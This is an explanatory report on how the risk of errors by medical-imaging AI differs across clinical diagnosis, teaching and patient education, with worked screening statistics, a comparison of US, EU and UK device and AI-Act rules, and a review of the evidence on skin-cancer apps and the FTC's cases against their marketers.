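# Patient-safety requirements for AI that reads medical images: clinical diagnosis compared with teaching and patient education

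## What a wrong answer costs in diagnosis, teaching and patient education

Artificial intelligence (AI) for medical imaging is software that takes an X-ray, scan or photograph and returns a finding, such as a marked shadow on a lung or a probability of cancer. Developers train it on large collections of images for which doctors have already settled on a diagnosis. Hospitals use it to help read mammograms and chest X-rays, teachers use it to train students and clinicians, and patients come across it in apps that explain test results.

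In the United States and Europe, software that guides a patient's care generally has to meet accuracy and safety requirements for medical devices. A product sold for teaching or patient education usually has to meet few or none of them. Which rules apply depends largely on the product's intended use, meaning the purpose its maker claims for it. The usual justification is that a wrong answer does more damage in a clinic than in a classroom. That is often true, but the damage also depends on several factors besides the setting, which can be combined with simple arithmetic.

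### One X-ray, three uses

Take a chest X-ray with a faint shadow in the upper right lung, and a model that overlooks the shadow and returns "normal".

In clinical diagnosis, a doctor uses the model's output to decide the patient's care. If the model misses a cancer and the doctor accepts its answer of "normal", nobody orders a CT scan (a more detailed, cross-sectional X-ray) and the patient goes home untreated.

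Five years later, the same film appears in a quiz for radiology students, with the patient's name removed. A biopsy has already shown that the shadow was cancer. A student who agrees with the model's wrong answer loses a mark and the tutor points out the shadow, but no patient's care depends on the student's answer.

Patient education means helping people understand a condition, test or result without making a new diagnosis or recommending treatment. Suppose a radiologist has already reported a shadow on an X-ray and a doctor has booked a CT scan. The patient then opens an app that shows the X-ray and explains it in plain words. If the app fails to mark the shadow, the patient may be confused or wonder whether the scan is necessary, but the scan is still booked. If the app tells the patient the shadow looks harmless, it is making a diagnosis, which is outside patient education.

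Regulators reason similarly about software that is already a medical device. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators, counts two otherwise identical products as "distinct devices" if their contexts of use differ. The main hazard of such software is usually wrong, late or missing information, so the harm depends on what somebody does with it.

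### What 90% accuracy means in screening

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Prevalence is the share of the tested group that has the disease. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which is what a patient wants to know after a positive result.

Many imaging models produce a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which the model flags an image. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that both measures are fairly stable for a given test, whereas predictive values change with prevalence.

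Suppose 10,000 people have a screening X-ray, 1% of them are ill, and the model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Model clears | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 90 divided by 1,080, or about 8%. Eleven of every twelve flagged people are healthy. The general formula is:

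positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If prevalence rises to 10%, as it might among patients whose doctors already suspect disease, the same model's positive predictive value is 50%.

The example assumes a model that is more accurate than ordinary chest X-rays. A meta-analysis of patients who came to primary care with symptoms, *The diagnostic performance of chest radiographs for lung malignancy*, put sensitivity at 81% and specificity at 68%. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reported better results for AI. It pooled 11 studies of software that separates normal from abnormal chest X-rays without a radiologist, and found a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 94.8%. However, the 95% confidence interval for specificity ran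 from 53.0% to 99.7%. Among the 9,900 healthy people in the example, that range corresponds to between about 30 and more than 4,600 false alarms.

Predictive value is also low in real screening programmes. The largest study in that review covered 1.3 million X-rays from visa-screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, where about 1.5% of the films were abnormal. According to counts the reviewers reconstructed, the software correctly flagged 18,883 films and wrongly flagged 354,308, so roughly one flag in twenty was right. The yield was lower still in *Descriptive study of chest x-ray examination in mandatory annual health examinations* (Watanabe, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2022), which looked for lung cancer among 3.7 million workers in Japan. Of the 38,146 who needed a follow-up examination, 334 (under 1%) were found to have lung cancer. Only 37% of the 38,146 had a recorded follow-up,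 and even among those the share with cancer was about 2.4%.

### What follows for the 10 and the 990

The 10 ill people whom the model clears are falsely reassured that nothing is wrong, so their care comes late. They are hard to find afterwards because 99.9% of the 8,920 people cleared are healthy. *Interpreting negative test results when assessing cancer risk in general practice* describes the same difficulty for family doctors (GPs). They can largely trust a negative chest X-ray in any one patient, mainly because cancer is rare, but the common first-line tests miss between one in ten and one in five of the cancers present.

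*Missed detection of lung cancer on chest X-rays*, a report from HSSIB, England's health-safety investigator, describes one such patient. Tracey was 49, had never smoked, and kept returning to her GP practice with a cough and breathlessness. Three chest X-rays raised no suspicion of cancer. About nine months after her first visit, a CT scan showed a likely lung cancer that appeared to have spread throughout her lungs. The investigators warned that a clear X-ray report can also falsely reassure the GP, who then stops looking. Hislop (2026) reports in *Making cancer care safer* that chest X-rays can still miss around 20% of lung cancers.

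Such delays are well documented, but their effect on survival is uncertain. Bradley, Bhartia and colleagues (2021), in *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes*, studied 2,129 lung-cancer patients in Leeds whose GP had requested a chest X-ray in the year before diagnosis. The first X-ray was negative for 376 of them. Their median time to diagnosis was 204 days, against 43 days for the others, but the researchers found no evidence of a later stage or shorter survival. Confounding probably explains some of this, since large tumours are both easier to see and more likely to be advanced. But among patients whose diagnosis took longer than six weeks, late-stage disease was more common after a negative X-ray (64% against 55%).

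The 990 healthy people go back for more tests. Participants in an English trial of a cancer screening test, interviewed for *Experience of NHS diagnostic investigation following a multi-cancer early detection (MCED) screening*, said that waiting for results was worrying and that quick appointments were a relief. A few people have an invasive procedure they did not need. In *A population-based cohort study of chest x-ray screening in smokers*, 224 of 5,581 X-rays were positive, 34 screens led to a cancer diagnosis, and doctors carried out nine invasive procedures on benign lesions. At that rate, 990 false alarms would lead to nearly 50 such procedures. The rate is higher in *Age-Based Screening for Lung Cancer Surveillance in the US*, which models CT screening and projects 260,000 invasive procedures and 1,000 complications a year from 3.3 million false positives. At that rate, the 990 people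 would have nearly 80 procedures, and about one false alarm in 3,300 would lead to a complication.

A false alarm can also lead to false reassurance later. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’*, a systematic review of mostly qualitative research, found that an all-clear can be associated with delays in seeking help when symptoms return or new ones appear. Patients interviewed for *Unintended consequences of an ‘all-clear’ diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms* described such delays months or even years afterwards. Focus group participants in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result* thought a negative result might stop them from seeking help for a while, but not if symptoms persisted. However, they were largely predicting what they would do, which is weaker evidence than accounts of what people did.

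### The same errors in a teaching file

On a teaching file of 10,000 chest X-rays with the same mix of ill and healthy people, the model would make the same 10 misses and 990 false alarms. But a biopsy, a later scan or years of follow-up has already settled every diagnosis, and the correct answer is given beside each image. Nobody calls the 990 people back, and the 10 were diagnosed long ago. A tutor can also use the errors, because an X-ray that the software misreads is a good one to discuss. HSSIB suggested that educational platforms could help staff who report chest X-rays develop their skills and assess their own performance.

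A teacher would probably choose a set of films in which more than 1% show disease. If half of 1,000 films show disease, the model finds 450 cases, misses 50 and raises 50 false alarms, so its positive predictive value is 90%. Students who have seen its flags prove right nine times in ten may trust them as much in a screening clinic, where the same model's flags are right one time in twelve.

In teaching, a model's wrong answer does little harm only if students also see an answer key that comes from another source. If the software supplies the key, students learn the error and may later apply it to a patient. Trainees may also find it hard to question the model's answers. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* identifies young pathologists as the group most vulnerable to over-reliance on AI.

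### Multiplying out the harm

Risk management for medical devices often treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. To compare the three uses, it helps to break the probability into parts and to count the people involved:

expected harm = number of people exposed × error rate × chance that nobody catches the error × chance that someone acts on it × severity

Article 7 of the EU's AI Act contains a comparable list of criteria. When the European Commission considers adding a use to the Act's list of high-risk uses, it must consider how widely people use the system, whether a human can override it, how intense the harm could be and how many people it could affect, how far those people depend on the outcome, and whether anyone can reverse that outcome. These criteria are separate from device law.

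One unit of severity is a cancer diagnosis that comes months late. In the screening example, 1% of the people screened are ill and the model misses a tenth of them, so the error rate for misses is 0.1% of everyone screened. The chances in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how the product varies.

| Use | People exposed | Error rate | Nobody catches it | Someone acts on it | Severity | Late diagnoses |
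|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, no radiologist | 10,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 80% | 1 | 8 |
| Screening, radiologist catches 80% of misses | 10,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 80% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Teaching file with known answers | 10,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 1% | 1 | 0.005 |
| Patient-education app, no clinician | 5,000,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 5% | 1 | 250 |

False alarms need a separate calculation, with an error rate of 9.9% and a much lower severity.

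The example assumes that the checking radiologist catches 80% of errors, which cuts the expected harm by four-fifths, but that rate is generous. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed mammograms that another radiologist or an AI system had already marked. They corrected 20 of 52 misses and 193 of 394 false alarms. At that rate for misses, the 8 late diagnoses in the example would fall only to about 5. The radiologists also overruled 13 of 316 correct cancer findings. At that rate, the check would lose nearly 4 of the 90 cancers that the model finds in the example, about as many as it recovers. Cancer was far more common in this test than in real screening, so the rates may not carry over, but the test shows that a checker can add errors as well as remove them.

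Human checking is less effective when the checker relies on the AI, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), five radiologists missed 2.7% of cancers on a small number of chest X-rays when working unaided, and 21% to 33% when given a sham AI result of "normal" for the same X-rays.

A radiologist can catch errors only in the images they see. IMDRF describes "conditionally autonomous" software, which can filter out normal findings by itself and send only abnormal ones to a clinician. A radiologist working with such software can dismiss many of the 990 false alarms but never sees the 10 missed cancers, so those errors still go uncaught at this stage.

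The last row of the table covers a free app that explains chest X-rays. Most of its users have a doctor's report and follow it, so only one in twenty is assumed to act on a false all-clear. Each user's risk of a late diagnosis is 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in 1,250 for a person in the unchecked screening programme. But with five million users, the app causes about thirty times as many late diagnoses in total as the programme, and it would cause more than the programme with anything over 160,000 users. Regulators could reasonably disagree about whether such an app is low-risk, depending on whether they look at the risk to each user or the total number of late diagnoses.

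Each result is only as reliable as its inputs. IMDRF acknowledges that there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability of software failure, and suggests assuming that the software will fail and estimating the other factors. Multiplying averages can also understate the harm, because the factors influence one another. For example, a fluent, confident error is both harder to catch and more tempting to act on. Judging whether any real educational product comes close to the last row requires evidence on how many people use it and what they do after reading its answer.

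## How the law separates diagnostic software from educational software

Under device law in the United States and the European Union, regulators first decide whether a product is a medical device, meaning that its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. If it is, they then consider how dangerous an error could be. The number of users hardly matters. A free app that explains chest X-rays in general terms to five million people may face no device rules, while software that marks shadows for radiologists at one small hospital generally needs clearance before its maker can sell it.

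### How regulators work out intended use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its regulations define intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling, so the agency does not have to accept the maker's stated purpose. It can consider labels, advertisements, remarks by sales staff, the product's design and how the maker distributes it. If an app is labelled "for education only" but its advertisements promise to tell people whether a cough is a sign of cancer, the FDA can rely on the advertisements. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, has separately acted against makers of skin-cancer apps over misleading claims.

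A product's design can also suggest a clinical purpose. A quiz that shows only its own library of old X-rays is of little use on a ward. Adding an upload button, a box for the patient's symptoms and a link to the hospital's records suggests clinical use, even if the label says "education only". *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a legal article on JD Supra, warns that labelling, claims or functions that suggest clinical decision-making can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight.

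How customers use a product matters less. If a firm knows that doctors use its cleared device for an uncleared purpose, the FDA does not treat that knowledge alone as proof of a new intended use.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, regulators determine a product's "intended purpose" from its label, instructions, promotional material and the maker's clinical evaluation. Design is not on that list, so the maker's words matter more in Europe than in the United States. Because promotional material counts, a maker cannot escape the rules by putting its medical claims in an app-store description instead of on the label.

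### US device classes and routes to market

US law sorts devices into three classes by risk.

| Class | Risk | Main duties | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | General controls, including registration, accurate labelling and reports of serious incidents | Usually no review before sale |
| II | Moderate | General controls, plus special controls for that type of device, such as specific performance tests | 510(k) clearance, or De Novo authorization for a new type |
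| III | High | General controls, plus the conditions of the device's own approval | Premarket approval |

For 510(k) clearance, the maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the US market. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ only if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the maker's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. For software that marks possible lung nodules on X-rays, the FDA's special controls include evidence that clinicians read images better with the software than without it, but the maker does not have to show that patients live longer.

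US law places a new kind of device, one with no existing equivalent, in class III by default. De Novo authorization moves it down to class I or II if the maker can show that general and special controls are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. The FDA then writes a rule for the new type, and later makers can apply for 510(k) clearance by comparing their devices with the first one. In 2018, the agency authorized OsteoDetect, which marks wrist fractures on X-rays, through this route and created a class II category for software that both detects and helps to diagnose abnormalities.

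Premarket approval is the most demanding route. The maker must prove that the device is safe and effective with evidence about the device itself, usually including clinical trials, and the FDA normally inspects the manufacturing. Most imaging AI does not go through this route. In 2020, the FDA moved software that detects lung nodules on X-rays from class III to class II.

### The exemption for decision support software

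Hospitals also use a great deal of software that advises doctors without looking at images. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some of it from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
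2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software when deciding a patient's care.

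Three programs that use a radiologist's written report rather than the image itself show how the last criterion works. A program that takes a patient's age, sex and reported low bone density and lists follow-up options for a doctor can qualify as non-device software. A program that suggests next steps after a mammogram report is a device if the doctor cannot find out which parts of the record it used or what kinds of patients its developers tested it on. A program that uses reported findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a specialist centre is also a device, because the doctor has no time to check the basis for its output.

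The FDA's concern is automation bias. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by lawyers at Cooley, objects that the agency supports this concern with a single article, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute. That citation is thin, but there is better evidence. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists missed far more cancers after seeing a false "normal" result.

#### Why image analysis fails

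An AI model that reads X-rays fails the criterion on medical images, no matter how well its output is explained. The FDA counts X-rays, CT scans, ultrasound, pathology slides and medical photographs of skin as medical images. An ordinary photograph also counts if software analyses it for a medical purpose. The agency defines analysis broadly, to include enhancing an image, taking a measurement, distinguishing normal from abnormal structures and locating a suspected nodule. Software that gives a doctor a ranked list of possible diagnoses is a device if it bases the list on an image, although ranked lists are otherwise acceptable.

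This criterion depends on the type of input, not on the harm an error could do. Software that measures a harmless cyst on a scan is a device, while software that ranks chemotherapy drugs from a patient's written diagnosis can be exempt, even though a bad ranking could do more harm. One defence of the distinction is that a doctor can check a drug recommendation against the published trials behind it, whereas a radiologist can check a neural network's score against the image but has no similar way to check how the network produced it.

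A product that fails the exemption is a device only if it has a medical purpose. The FDA gives the example of software that analyses a person's retina to unlock a secure building, which is not a device even though it examines the same part of the body as a test for diabetic eye disease. By the same reasoning, software that analyses an old X-ray purely to teach students should not be a device either.

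#### Why software for patients falls outside

Congress wrote the exemption for health professionals, who have the training to question a recommendation. The FDA concludes that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One of its examples is a program that helps people with diabetes calculate their insulin dose. An app that analyses a user's X-ray and advises a CT scan would not qualify for the exemption, because it analyses an image and because it advises a patient. Either reason alone would disqualify it.

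### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on decision support software on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation. The law firm Covington calls it a helpful clarification rather than a fundamental shift, and the details support that description.

The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 version, a program had to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption, even where only one made medical sense. The FDA now says it will exercise enforcement discretion in such cases, meaning it will not enforce device rules if the software meets the other criteria. Cooley reads this as making such software "non-device". Under the guidance, however, software that gives a specific diagnostic output or directive still does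 not qualify for the exemption. The agency is choosing not to enforce the rules, and it could reverse that choice without any change in the law. Covington notes that the FDA has not defined when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

The FDA is equally lenient with some risk scores. A program can qualify if it predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking history and a blood test, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. In radiology, the leniency covers software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings, with a suggested diagnosis for the doctor to revise. If the software also analyzes the image to produce the findings, it remains a device that the agency will oversee.

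The revision did not change the legal status of most imaging AI. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who expects little effect on traditional radiology AI. The FDA also still treats software for urgent decisions as a device, but its reason is now that the doctor lacks time to review the recommendation.

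The FDA did not relax its position on patients either. Earlier drafts of the 2022 guidance had proposed enforcement discretion for some consumer tools, according to Covington, but the agency dropped the idea and did not revive it in 2026. The revised guidance mentions AI techniques only in passing and does not explain how a chatbot could meet the criteria. In August the FDA (2026) invited comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices.

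### Wellness and patient education

The FDA states that software giving patients recommendations is a device, but patients can download thousands of health apps that the agency has never reviewed. Some of these apps are not legally devices, and others are devices for which the FDA has chosen not to enforce its device requirements.

General wellness products may or may not count as medical devices. Under the Cures Act, software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), sets out a wider policy. The agency extends enforcement discretion to low-risk products that link a healthy lifestyle to a lower risk or impact of certain chronic diseases. A product is not low-risk if it is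 invasive or implanted, or if its technology could endanger people without specific controls.

Since January 2026 the policy has also covered some wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure or oxygen levels through the skin. The maker must not present the wearable as a way to diagnose disease or replace an authorized device, and the product must not prompt a specific clinical action. If it shows numbers that look like clinical readings, the maker must have validated them. A sleep tracker with validated blood-pressure readings could meet these conditions, but an X-ray model for detecting lung cancer could not, because that purpose is diagnostic even if the maker makes claims about healthy living.

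The FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* includes educational software such as flash cards with medical images, question-and-answer quizzes, surgical training videos and apps for board-exam preparation. These products train health professionals and do not help them assess a specific patient.

The same list covers general patient education. An app can inform people about their condition or an upcoming procedure, or suggest questions for their doctor. It can tailor the material to the individual, though the FDA describes this as filtering information by a patient's characteristics. An app may also display a patient's test results and images, a health professional's findings and general background information, but it becomes a device if the maker intends it to interpret or analyse the results.

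The FDA applies enforcement discretion to symptom checkers. Another FDA list gives 19 examples of software that may meet the definition of a device but poses a lower risk to the public. One uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a professional, and another recommends the right type of health care facility. None of the 19 analyses a medical image, so a developer who adds a photograph or scan to a symptom checker cannot rely on them.

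The boundary may change. In January Covington reported that the FDA planned to revise its policy on mobile medical apps during the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, and that the revision might clarify which symptom checkers the agency tolerates and which it regulates. According to the FDA's *Step 7*, the agency generally concentrates on device software that could endanger a patient if it did not work as intended. This approach is closer to the expected-harm reasoning of the previous section, but the agency applies it only after deciding that the software is a device.

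### Rule 11 and the AI Act in Europe

Rule 11 of the European Medical Device Regulation is specific to software. It classifies software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions according to the harm those decisions could cause.

| What a decision based on the software could cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
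| Anything less serious | IIa |

Software that monitors the body's functions is in class IIa or IIb, and all other medical software is in class I. Makers of class I software can generally declare for themselves that it meets the requirements and apply the CE mark. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation (a notified body) must first check the maker's quality management and technical documents, including the clinical evidence. Almost all software that reads medical images for diagnosis is in class IIa or higher.

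Read literally, Rule 11 would put much cancer software in class III, since a missed cancer can kill. Under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national regulators, the class also depends on how much the decision relies on the software. For a life-threatening condition, software that delivers the diagnosis itself is in class III, but software that guides a clinician's next step is in class IIb. The guidance is not binding, so two notified bodies can classify similar products differently. In terms of the harm formula in the previous section, the class depends on severity and, through the guidance, on reliance on the software. The notified body considers the error rate later, when it examines the evidence, and the number of users does not affect the class.

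The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes any AI medical device that device law requires a notified body to check. Nearly all diagnostic imaging AI falls into this group. The maker will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable and representative data, keep records, provide for human oversight, and meet requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity. Much of this overlaps with what device law already requires.

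These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

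A maker that sells the first copy of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This may tempt some makers to put off improvements. For systems intended for public authorities, which could include some public hospitals, the duties apply from 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

The content of the duties is also unsettled. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where makers can skip an AI Act requirement because device law already gives equal protection. Medical Device Network reported that the Commission proposed a bigger change in December 2025, which would have taken medical devices out of the Act's high-risk category. The July 2026 amendment moved machinery to a lighter regime but left medical devices in that category.

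The AI Act also covers some educational software that medical device law does not. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that evaluates learning outcomes in schools, universities and vocational training. Under the European Union's amended timetable, the duties for these uses begin on 2 December 2027, eight months before those for medical devices.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still bases its rules on the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which carried older EU directives into UK law. Whether software counts as a medical device again depends on the maker's intended purpose. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, does not accept a disclaimer such as "this is not a medical device" if the maker claims or implies a medical use elsewhere.

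The older directives have no equivalent of the EU's Rule 11. Software that allows direct diagnosis can be in class IIa, but much medical software is in class I, where makers certify their own products. In 2022 the UK government set out plans to move more software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts devices with a CE mark, so a maker that has met the EU's stricter rules can sell there without a separate British assessment. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act.

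### One X-ray model, four products

Suppose a company has a model that marks suspicious shadows on chest X-rays and sells it in four forms, all equally accurate.

| Product | US | EU device law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic aid for radiologists | Device, class II, 510(k) | Device, probably class IIa or IIb | High-risk from August 2028 |
| Student quiz on old X-rays | Not a device | Not a device | High-risk from December 2027 if it evaluates students |
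| General explainer for the public | Not a device | Not a device | Not high-risk |
| Explainer that analyses the user's own X-ray | Probably a device, with no obvious equivalent | Probably a device, class uncertain | High-risk if in class IIa or above |

The diagnostic aid is the easiest product to classify in the United States, where the FDA already has a class II category for it. In Europe its class is uncertain, because lung cancer can be fatal but a radiologist still reads every film. The US category covers software that assists a clinician, so a version of the same model sold for use without a radiologist would probably need De Novo authorization or premarket approval. In Europe, that version would be more likely to fall into class III.

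Under the FDA's list, the quiz is fairly clearly not a medical device, although the list's examples are of fixed teaching material and do not mention software that analyses images. EU guidance leads to the same result because software must act for the benefit of individual patients to count as a medical device, and the quiz does not benefit the patients whose old images it uses. However, if students can upload a current patient's X-ray, the software works as a diagnostic aid, and a US regulator could treat it as one.

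Under the AI Act, the quiz's classification depends on who marks the answers. If a university uses the model to grade students or decide what they study next, the model is evaluating learning outcomes and is probably high-risk. If a tutor has decided the answers in advance and the model's marks are only for discussion, it probably is not. The company's quiz could therefore have no medical-device duties but face the AI Act's requirements sooner than its diagnostic aid does.

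The general explainer uses stock X-rays to show what a shadow, a fracture or a healthy lung looks like. It resembles the patient-education products on the FDA's list, and under European law it has no medical purpose for any particular person. If the company adds a chatbot, the AI Act requires it to make clear that users are talking to a machine. Difficulties start when a user asks the chatbot about their own result.

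The app that explains a user's own scan is the hardest to classify. In the United States, it can show the X-ray beside the radiologist's report and add general information about lung nodules without counting as a medical device. Once its model examines the image and marks a shadow, the app is interpreting the result. The FDA counts locating a suspected nodule as image analysis, and none of its published examples exempts such a product. The company could argue that the app is patient education in the ordinary sense, because the radiologist has already reported the shadow and the app makes no new diagnosis. The company would struggle to obtain 510(k) clearance by comparing the app with its own diagnostic aid, because a tool for patients has a different intended use from one for clinicians.

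The distinction is more debatable if the app only rewrites the radiologist's report in plain words and never opens the image. The FDA allows general information about a professional's findings but not software intended to interpret them, and a plain-language version of "spiculated nodule" could be either. "A lump with spiky edges" is a translation, but adding "which is often a sign of cancer" tells the patient what the finding may mean.

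In Europe, the status of an app that explains medical images to patients depends on whether the company intends people to use the explanation in decisions about their health. If the app tells users that a shadow looks harmless, some will decide not to see a doctor, and Rule 11 points to at least class IIa. If the company says the app only helps users understand what their doctor has told them, it could argue for class I or for no device status at all. Class I would exempt it from notified-body review and the AI Act's high-risk duties, so the company has a strong incentive to describe the app that way.

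## Skin-cancer apps sold for educational purposes

By 2011, developers were selling phone apps that rated a mole's risk of melanoma, the deadliest of the common skin cancers, from a photograph. Developers typically included disclaimers that the apps were for education only and did not give a diagnosis. The apps worked much like the one in the previous section that analyses a user's own X-ray, except that no doctor had looked at the mole first.

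### Four apps and 188 photographs

*Diagnostic Inaccuracy of Smartphone Applications for Melanoma Detection* (Wolf, Moreau and colleagues, 2013) tested four such apps, which it did not name. The test used 188 photographs that a dermatology department had taken of patients' moles and other pigmented lesions before removing them. A pathologist had examined the removed tissue and found 60 melanomas and 128 benign lesions. Three apps analysed the photographs with an algorithm, and the fourth sent them to a dermatologist, who replied within 24 hours.

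Sensitivity ranged from 6.8% to 98.1%, and specificity from 30.4% to 93.7%. The app that relied on a dermatologist had the highest sensitivity. The best of the three algorithms classified 18 of the 60 melanomas (30%) as benign, according to MDedge's *Don't trust apps to spot skin cancer* (2013). The worst missed 56, according to Live Science's *Smartphone Apps for Skin Cancer*. All four apps carried the educational disclaimer.

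This was a case-control study, meaning the researchers chose how many melanomas and how many benign lesions to include. Almost a third of their photographs showed melanoma, far more than in everyday use, so the study's predictive values do not apply to everyday use. The positive predictive values were 33.3% to 42.1%. If 10 of every 10,000 moles that people photograph were melanomas, even an app with the highest specificity in the test would wrongly flag about 630 benign moles, and fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

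Negative predictive value, the share of lesions labelled benign that really were benign, ranged from 65.4% to 97.0%. An app that labelled every photograph in the set benign would have scored 68%. The lowest-scoring app did no better than that, so its "benign" result provided almost no information.

Sensitivity and specificity apply better to everyday use, but not perfectly. Doctors had already decided to remove every lesion in the test, and ordinary moles are probably easier to recognize as benign, so specificity may be higher in everyday use. But the researchers used only close-up clinic photographs and excluded lesions with unclear pathology, so sensitivity may be lower when people take their own pictures at home. The sample was also small. The best algorithm found 42 of 60 melanomas, so the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is roughly 57% to 80%.

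### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

In February 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced cases against the marketers of two melanoma apps. Health Discovery Corporation had sold MelApp since 2011 for $1.99. Kristi Kimball's company launched Mole Detective in January 2012, and Avrom Lasarow's company took over its marketing that August, charging up to $4.99. Users of both apps photographed a mole and entered some other information, and the app then rated the melanoma risk as low, medium or high.

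The FTC alleged that the marketers lacked adequate evidence for their claims that the apps could accurately analyse melanoma risk, even at an early stage. It also alleged that Health Discovery had claimed that science had proven MelApp's accuracy. The commission brought the cases under advertising law, so it did not have to show that either app was a medical device.

The settlements barred the marketers from claiming that a device detects melanoma, or improves a user's chances of finding it early, unless tests on people support the claim, but they did not ban the apps themselves. The FTC's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief*, which Kimball accepted, also requires that qualified researchers run the test blinded, under the conditions in which people use the product, and on a representative range of skin lesions. A test like Wolf's would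 not meet those requirements, because it used clinic photographs of lesions that doctors had already chosen to remove.

Health Discovery had to give up $17,963, and Kimball and her company $3,930. Lasarow settled later that year. His order set a judgment of $58,623 but suspended it because he could not pay, according to the FTC.

MDedge put US sales at more than $17,000 for MelApp and more than $50,000 for Mole Detective. At the listed prices, that is at least 8,500 copies of MelApp and 10,000 of Mole Detective, which is few by the standards of a modern app. The Hill's *Detecting melanoma?* reported that neither app was in Apple's store by the time of the February settlements. MelApp had gone on sale about four years earlier, and nobody had to test it before then.

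### Apps on sale since then

The market has grown without an increase in evidence for most products. AJMC's *AI Dermatology Mobile Apps Have Critical Efficacy, Safety Gaps, Review Says* (2024) reports that Wongvibulsin and colleagues searched the Apple and Android stores in late 2023 and found 41 dermatology apps with AI features. Of these, 32 were for patients and 14 were for detecting skin cancer. None had FDA approval, and only two of the 14 apps based in Europe had EU approval.

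Ten of the 41 apps claimed to be able to diagnose, but none of those ten had a scientific publication to support the claim. Eight of the ten carried a warning that results could be inaccurate or were not a formal diagnosis. Five of the 41 apps were supported by peer-reviewed papers, and only one of those papers reported a prospective trial at several centres, according to Practical Dermatology's *Analysis of Dermatology Mobile Apps with AI Capability Reveals Weaknesses, Transparency Concerns* (2024).

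*Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, a systematic review of the literature up to April 2019, found nine studies of the accuracy of six apps. Most of the studies were small and poorly designed, and clinicians rather than app users chose the lesions and took the pictures.

*Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* reports a later test of SkinVision, an app with a CE mark, on 1,204 pigmented lesions. The app's sensitivity for melanoma ranged from 41.3% to 83.3%, depending on whether the researchers compared it with pathology results or with a combination of expert and computer assessments. It rated lesions as suspicious 27 times as often as dermatologists did. The researchers acknowledge that SkinVision gives a risk rating and not a diagnosis, but a user who followed every warning would make many unnecessary appointments.

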